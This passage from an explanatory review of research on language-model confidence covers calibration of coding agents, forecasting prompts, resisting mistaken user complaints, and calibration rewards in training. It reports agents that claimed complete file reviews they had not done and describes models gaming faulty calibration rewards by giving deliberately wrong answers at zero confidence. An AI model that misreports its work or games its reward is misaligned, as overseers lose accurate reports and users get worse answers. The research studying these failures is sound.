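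| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence, looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

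The search improved calibration for all three models, but they were still overconfident by at least 20 points. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Finding real bugs should lower estimates more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, so the instruction had only made the model more pessimistic. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The differences for Gemini and Claude are in the right direction, but chance could explain them (p = 0.18 and 0.09), partly because so few patches worked.

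For GPT, a statistical correction did better than the search. The researchers used a standard formula to rescale the ordinary estimates to match the actual results, which reduced the ECE to 0.01. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every patch 35% would have reduced it to zero. That would also have given a Brier score of

0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23

compared with 0.40 for the ordinary reviews and 0.31 for the search. But it wouldn't tell a developer which patches to check. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same problem on two sets of programming tasks. Rescaling greatly improved Brier scores, but the new estimates were hardly better than quoting the overall pass rate every time.

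Seeing more of the work didn't clearly help either. Copies that saw only the task, before any attempt, had slightly higher AUROCs than ordinary reviewers of the finished patch, although the differences were not significant. A plausible patch may anchor the reviewer's judgment. Agents' confidence often fell as they worked, but by similar amounts on successful and unsuccessful attempts.

Agreement between models was also a poor guide. On 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed beforehand on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Many of them predicted success for attempts that failed.

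Overconfidence persists in newer models. In Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that turned out to be suitable for the test, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Selection probably explains some of the gap, because a list of the problems a model rates most promising will include many that it has overestimated.

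The model's ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given a chance of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, a mathematician could reasonably use the model's confidence to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model will solve.

### Prompts for better forecasts

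*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a direct warning about overconfidence. Four models from 2024 answered 100 yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year. The researchers compared a plain prompt with 37 variations and measured accuracy with the Brier score.

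| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 points |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose, evaluate and select a forecast | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

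The warning didn't affect the models' accuracy or even make them more cautious. But their forecasts were already close to 50%, so they may have had little overconfidence to remove.

Asking about similar cases helped a little, as it seems to have helped the human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, but the improvement was significant only in the simpler of two planned analyses. The last two prompts clearly did harm. Both made forecasts more extreme without new facts to justify it. Bayes's rule is sound, but a model that has to guess the likelihood ratios can turn its guesses into a confident forecast.

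A second study combined the more promising prompts and added two models that reason before answering. No prompt reliably helped, and one written by experienced human forecasters made the forecasts significantly worse.

### Recording the evidence before a complaint

Models also have to reconsider their work when a user objects to it. A *false reversal* occurs when a model gives in to a mistaken objection and spoils correct work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) proposes a remedy based on the writer Annie Duke's advice to record one's beliefs before learning how things turn out. Before seeing the user's reply, the model lists its main claims, the evidence for each and the probability that each is true. For example, it might give a 95% probability that a program handles empty input correctly and cite a passing test as evidence.

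When the reply arrives, the model works out which claims it concerns and applies this rule:

| | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim has a probability of 50% or more** | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault, and change the work only if the check confirms it |
| **Claim has a probability below 50%** | Ask a question before changing anything | Fix that part and leave the rest alone |

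In one test, five Gemini models judged whether patches met a list of requirements, then received a complaint that gave no example of a fault. Without the method, the models wrongly reversed their judgments on 9% to 28% of the requirements that the patches met. With it, one model did so 0.2% of the time and the others never did. This improvement is partly expected, because the rule requires a model to keep any claim with a probability of at least 50% when the complaint is vague. However, Bui found that neither the rule nor the record was enough on its own.

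Another test, on reports and calculations, varied when the models made the record. Each of the five models received mistaken complaints about 15 sound drafts and valid complaints about 5 flawed ones.

| Record | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Written before, without probabilities | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 |
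| Written before, with probabilities | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

A record made after the complaint helped little, probably because the complaint influenced what the model wrote. For a similar reason, fingerprint examiners describe the mark from the crime scene before they see the suspect's print. Making the record early was not enough by itself, although Bui emphasises timing. In the table, an early record without probabilities did hardly better than a late one with them. The early version without probabilities also had a weaker rule, which required the model to change any claim that the complaint contradicted. Probabilities gave the model a basis for keeping a claim even when the user disagreed.

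A model could also avoid false reversals by ignoring every complaint. Bui therefore gave four of the models 476 exam questions with hints, half of which wrongly challenged a right answer and half of which pointed out a real mistake. The measure was

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of mistaken hints resisted + share of valid hints accepted)

More forceful instructions to stand firm made the models reject more mistaken hints, but also more valid ones. Recording claims raised balanced accuracy by about 6 to 7 percentage points over no special instruction, and did at least as well as the best instruction to stand firm. The models had therefore become better at telling valid hints from mistaken ones, which they couldn't have done just by rejecting more hints.

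An early record can do harm if the model's first answer is a guess. On financial questions, smaller models often started with a wrong calculation, and keeping it lowered their accuracy. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had little to gain on the reports and calculations. It spoiled none of the 15 sound drafts without the method and spoiled one with it. Bui, who works at Google, tested only Gemini models and used simulated users. Real users often mix valid and mistaken points in one message.

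Bui also tried the method without any complaints. The model listed the claims that its draft depended on, checked the least certain ones and then submitted its answer. On expert questions, this raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 33.0% to 37.6% and improved its Brier score from 0.549 to 0.440. Some of the improvement in the Brier score may be simple arithmetic, because the model multiplied the probabilities of its claims to get its overall confidence. Three claims at 90% give

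0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

so confidence can fall even if the check finds nothing. That can't explain the improvement in accuracy. On 30 programming tasks, however, simply saving work regularly and reviewing the changes before submission accounted for five of the method's six extra successes.

### Agents that report work they have not done

Self-checks can also fail because the agent doesn't carry them out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files would have fit in every model's prompt. The researchers compared the agents' final reports with logs of what they had read.

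In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. A file counted as touched if the agent read even one line that appeared nowhere else. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. About 53% claimed the review was complete, and another 27% didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so such claims are probably less common in easier work. The results also don't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone.

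In another experiment with six of the models, agents that had to delegate parts of the review to other agents were more likely to touch every file. But when their reviews were incomplete, their reports were no more honest. It is safer to have ordinary software compare the list of files with the log and send the agent back to any files it missed.

### What makes a self-check useful

The self-checks that work best give the model something it didn't have or use the first time. This can be new evidence, a specific kind of fault to look for, or a commitment it made before anyone challenged it. New evidence has the strongest support, since checking a solution against a formula helped all five models that tried it. Support for looking for specific faults is weaker, because searching for bugs didn't make GPT-5.2-Codex any better at predicting which patches would fail.

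A model that has drafted a medical summary could compare each dose with the patient's record, which would give it evidence to check against, and search the record for allergies that the summary leaves out. Before a doctor comments on the draft, the model could also note which line of the record supports each dose, so that a vague objection doesn't make it change a correct dose. An instruction to "check your work carefully" doesn't specify any of these steps.

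These checks can still miss a mistake that comes from information the model lacks. If the record itself contains a dose that is dangerous for a child and the model lacks that information, the summary will pass the check because it matches the record. Catching the error requires a table of safe doses or a pharmacist's review.

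## Training models to report accurate confidence

Prompts and self-checks don't change the model itself. If a model reports near-certainty about everything, the developer has to correct for that in every conversation, and the remedies so far have only partly worked. Fine-tuning can change the confidence the model reports in the first place.

### Why guessing pays

Developers use *reinforcement learning* to train many models to reason. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of correctly guessing the year of a battle. A guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that incentives like this keep models *hallucinating*,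 or stating plausible falsehoods, much as students bluff on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

They blame tests as well as training, since developers want their models to do well on benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues would rather change the scoring of existing benchmarks than add new tests of hallucination. In their scheme, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, restate it, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, where the tester chooses t. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

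p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering. This would teach a model when to decline, but someone deciding which answers to check also needs to know whether an answer is 76% or 99% likely to be right.

A score of 1 or 0 rewards guessing, but it doesn't reward claims of certainty because it ignores stated confidence, so overconfidence is more of a side effect. Lee cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models trained on example answers tended to be calibrated, while training on rewards made them overconfident. When the rewards come from people's ratings, raters may also prefer answers that sound sure.

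### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward is the usual score minus the squared error of that confidence:

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

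If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest when it reports its true chance of being right. If p is 0.6, reporting 90% earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, and reporting 60% earns 0.36.

When a model reports its confidence accurately, its expected reward is p², which increases with p. A model choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and one with a 70% chance therefore still does better with the second, because the expected reward is 0.49 instead of 0.36.

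The reward still has to include the usual score for correctness. Without it, an accurate confidence report would earn −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that the answer is right. That is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. The model could therefore get the best possible reward by answering every question with nonsense and reporting zero confidence.

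### When a wrong answer earns more

Adding a score for correctness doesn't always prevent this. Suppose a developer replaces the squared error with the logarithmic score, which is also proper. A right answer then earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An answer with a 50% chance, reported accurately, earns

0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19

while a surely wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0. The model still has every reason to report its confidence accurately, but below a chance of about 65% it does better to give an answer that it knows is wrong.

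Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards resist this kind of gaming. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Reporting the true probability has to give the best expected reward, and a right answer has to earn at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence:

f(0) ≥ g(0)

Checking this at p = 0 is enough. If accurate reports maximize the expected reward, a small increase in p raises that reward at the rate f(p) − g(p), and this difference never shrinks as p rises.

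| Reward | Right answer at zero confidence | Wrong answer at zero confidence | When a surely wrong answer earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −1 | 0 | Below a 50% chance |
| Correctness plus log score | −∞ | 0 | Below a 65% chance |

Damani and colleagues had tried rewards that a model could game, but found no clear evidence of gaming. Tan and colleagues found it in a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B). They trained the model with each reward on questions about several paragraphs of text. Some questions were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The table shows the share of right answers when none (easy), one (medium) or both (hard) were missing.

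| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the log score did more damage than the doubled error, and the relative losses were largest on the hard questions. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A user might welcome that answer when the relevant paragraphs are missing, and Tan and colleagues leave open what a model should do then. But the model also gave that answer to many easy questions it could have answered correctly.

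Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did little harm on two other sets. A developer who tested a faulty reward on only one kind of question could therefore miss the problem.

Giving the log score less than a fifth of its original weight prevented any noticeable loss of accuracy. At that weight, a model gains from gaming the reward only when it has almost no chance of being right, and forbidding confidence below about 0.5% removes even that incentive. But one reward that met both conditions still lowered accuracy on the easier of the difficult mathematics problems from 53% to 33%. The conditions determine which behavior earns the most reward, but training doesn't always find that behavior.

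Another option is to train a model's answers and its confidence with different methods. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to diagnose four abdominal diseases. They used examples with the correct answer to teach it the diagnoses, and a log score to train only its confidence. The examples should keep training the model to give the right diagnosis, even if the log score alone would reward a wrong one.

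### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six new sets, ranging from trivia to mathematics and science.

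| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training produced the figures one would expect from a model that always claims to be 100% sure. If such a model is right 63% of the time, its ECE is 0.37 and its AUROC is 0.5. The researchers asked the ordinarily trained model for its confidence only during testing, so its training gave it no reason to choose one confidence level over another.

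The model was already overconfident before ordinary training, since its accuracy and ECE at that point imply an average confidence of about 93%. Ordinary training reduced ECE on the trained task because accuracy rose more than confidence. On the new tasks, accuracy barely changed while confidence rose towards 100%, so calibration got worse.

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task, with accuracy about one point lower. On new tasks, its ECE was 0.21, which is less than half that of ordinary training but still large. If all of that error were overconfidence, a model with an average confidence of 80% would be right only 59% of the time.

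Discrimination carried over to new tasks much better than calibration. The AUROC was 0.69 on the trained task and 0.68 on the new ones, so the model ranked its answers about as well on unfamiliar questions. A developer could use that ranking to decide which answers a reviewer should check first, even without trusting the percentages. When the model attempted a question several times, weighting its votes by confidence also improved accuracy.

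### Confidence that bunches at a few values

Ranking works only if the model uses enough different confidence levels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three open models before any calibration training. The models gave a confidence below 50% to fewer than 5% of their answers, and mostly used a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

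Reinforcement learning has trouble changing this because it can only reinforce what the model tries. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports either 90% or 30%. The training pushes it towards 30% with a strength of

share of attempts that report 30% × (reward for 30% − average reward)

When the model reports 30% in one attempt out of five, the push is about 16 times as strong as when it reports 30% in one out of a hundred. In one comparison after RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of math problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

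Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence:

target = ½ × share of the 50 answers that are right + ½ × a

If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one. Across all 50 answers, these targets average 40%, the model's actual success rate on the question. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of examples at every target level, so it learns to state low confidence as well as high. For wrong answers, they train it only on the stated confidence so that it doesn't learn the faulty reasoning.

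They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that they trained on mathematics.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination did best on every measure, and the extra stage also improved the average results of four other reinforcement learning methods without lowering accuracy. On other subjects, fine-tuning alone made the model's confidence more realistic on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61).

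Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trace part of the problem to having the model write its confidence as a number. A model picks each word partly at random, so it may report 60% for an answer on one attempt and 80% on the next. Its Brier score is then worse by 0.01 on average than if it had reported 70% both times, a difference equal to the variance of the two reports. A model can avoid this penalty by always giving the same figure for the same answer. In practice, models also reused the same few figures for many different answers.

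Their method, CREDO, doesn't ask the model for a number. It reserves two symbols, H and L, and calculates confidence from the probability that the model gives to each of them at the end of its answer:

confidence = P(H) / [P(H) + P(L)]

This can take any value between 0 and 1. It also lets training adjust the confidence directly, without waiting for the model to produce a better figure by chance.

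On mathematics, RLCR produced so few distinct confidence values that a developer could choose from only 15 cut-offs for accepting answers, compared with 372 for CREDO. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence under each method, 96.2% of CREDO's were right, compared with 91.0% of RLCR's. Part of that gap comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy. CREDO was also better calibrated outside the subject used for training. After training on programming, its ECE on mathematics was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR and 0.34 for ordinary training. But CREDO requires access to the model's probabilities, so a customer who sees only the text depends on the developer to provide the confidence figure.

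### Correcting the figures afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct the confidence it reports. *Temperature scaling* does this with a single number, T, chosen to fit the results on questions with known answers:

ln [new q / (1 − new q)] = ln [q / (1 − q)] / T

If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, a temperature T of about 2.6 lowers 90% confidence to 70%, and 80% to 63%. This adjustment takes little compute and can work well on questions like those used to choose T.

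The correction never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve the AUROC. For the coding agents, rescaling nearly eliminated the calibration error but didn't help identify which patches to check. It can't undo bunching either, because a model that reports 95% every time will get the same corrected figure every time.

Fan and colleagues tried a correction that, unlike the previous one, improved the AUROC more than the ECE. They replaced the number the model wrote with an average of all the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For a model with ordinary training, this raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered the ECE only from 0.20 to 0.19. The higher AUROC shows that the model's probabilities contained useful information missing from the number it wrote.

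Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a second model to predict whether the first one is right. Damani and colleagues trained one on the answers of their ordinary model. Its ECE was 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on new ones, not much worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. It was further behind on discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.58 on new tasks compared with RLCR's 0.68. A much simpler predictor, using only the first model's activations, had an ECE of 0.10 on the trained task but 0.38 on new ones.

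All of these corrections depend on the new questions resembling the old ones. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, points out that even informative self-assessments get worse when the kind of question changes. Suppose a hospital uses summaries about adults to choose a T that lowers 90% confidence to 70%. If the model is right on only half of its 90% answers when the summaries are about children, the corrected figure will still be 70%, which is 20 points too high.

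RLCR and rescaling could complement each other. RLCR's ranking stayed reliable on new tasks but its percentages did not, and rescaling can correct the percentages. To rescale, the hospital would need a few hundred summaries about children for which someone had established the right answers.

### Training that improves only its own test

Poor transfer also occurs outside confidence training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

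Misbehaviour and overconfidence are different problems, so these results don't predict how far calibration training will carry over to new tasks. RLCR did better than the direct training in Kutasov's experiments, since it made confidence more accurate on tasks outside its training. But in both studies the results looked best on questions that resembled the training, as they did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration training for people.

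A developer who has trained a model on trivia should therefore test its confidence on medical summaries before a hospital relies on it. Kutasov's results also suggest trying training that explains what a model should do and why, as well as adding more questions like those in the test. For confidence, that might mean examples in which a model works out what it doesn't know before it gives a figure. Damani and colleagues suspect that such reasoning is one reason RLCR carried over as well as it did, but they offer two other explanations.

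### How well current models do

Many tests of recent models measure whether they decline questions they can't answer, which is only part of calibration. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, reports

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post. In June 2026 the rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By this measure, GPT-5.5 declined only about one in seven of the questions that it failed to answer correctly.

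Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% by November. That was the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The minimum is necessary because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Voss presents the rate as a share of all questions, so it may not be directly comparable with the blog's figures. If the model got half of 100 questions right, it gave about two wrong answers by the blog's definition and about four by Voss's, which is very few either way.

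Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had no sources to consult. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence directly, though on older models. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from picking answers at random and always saying 25%.

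The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so reporting 83% confidence in every answer would have given it a score of about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence must have helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the benchmark. Warning it about overconfidence might have made its calibration worse, as the training course did for the intelligence analysts who were already too cautious about true-or-false statements.

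On other tasks, models make large errors in the opposite direction. Khaitan and colleagues report that when ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted which open conjectures it could settle, its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than saying 50% every time. In Lee's test with exam answers, five of six leading models stated confidence levels that gave no useful indication of which answers were right. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so the figure was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. The test was small, but it illustrates why 90% from one model may not mean the same as 90% from another. Before correcting a model's confidence, a developer has to find out whether it is too high or too low on that task.
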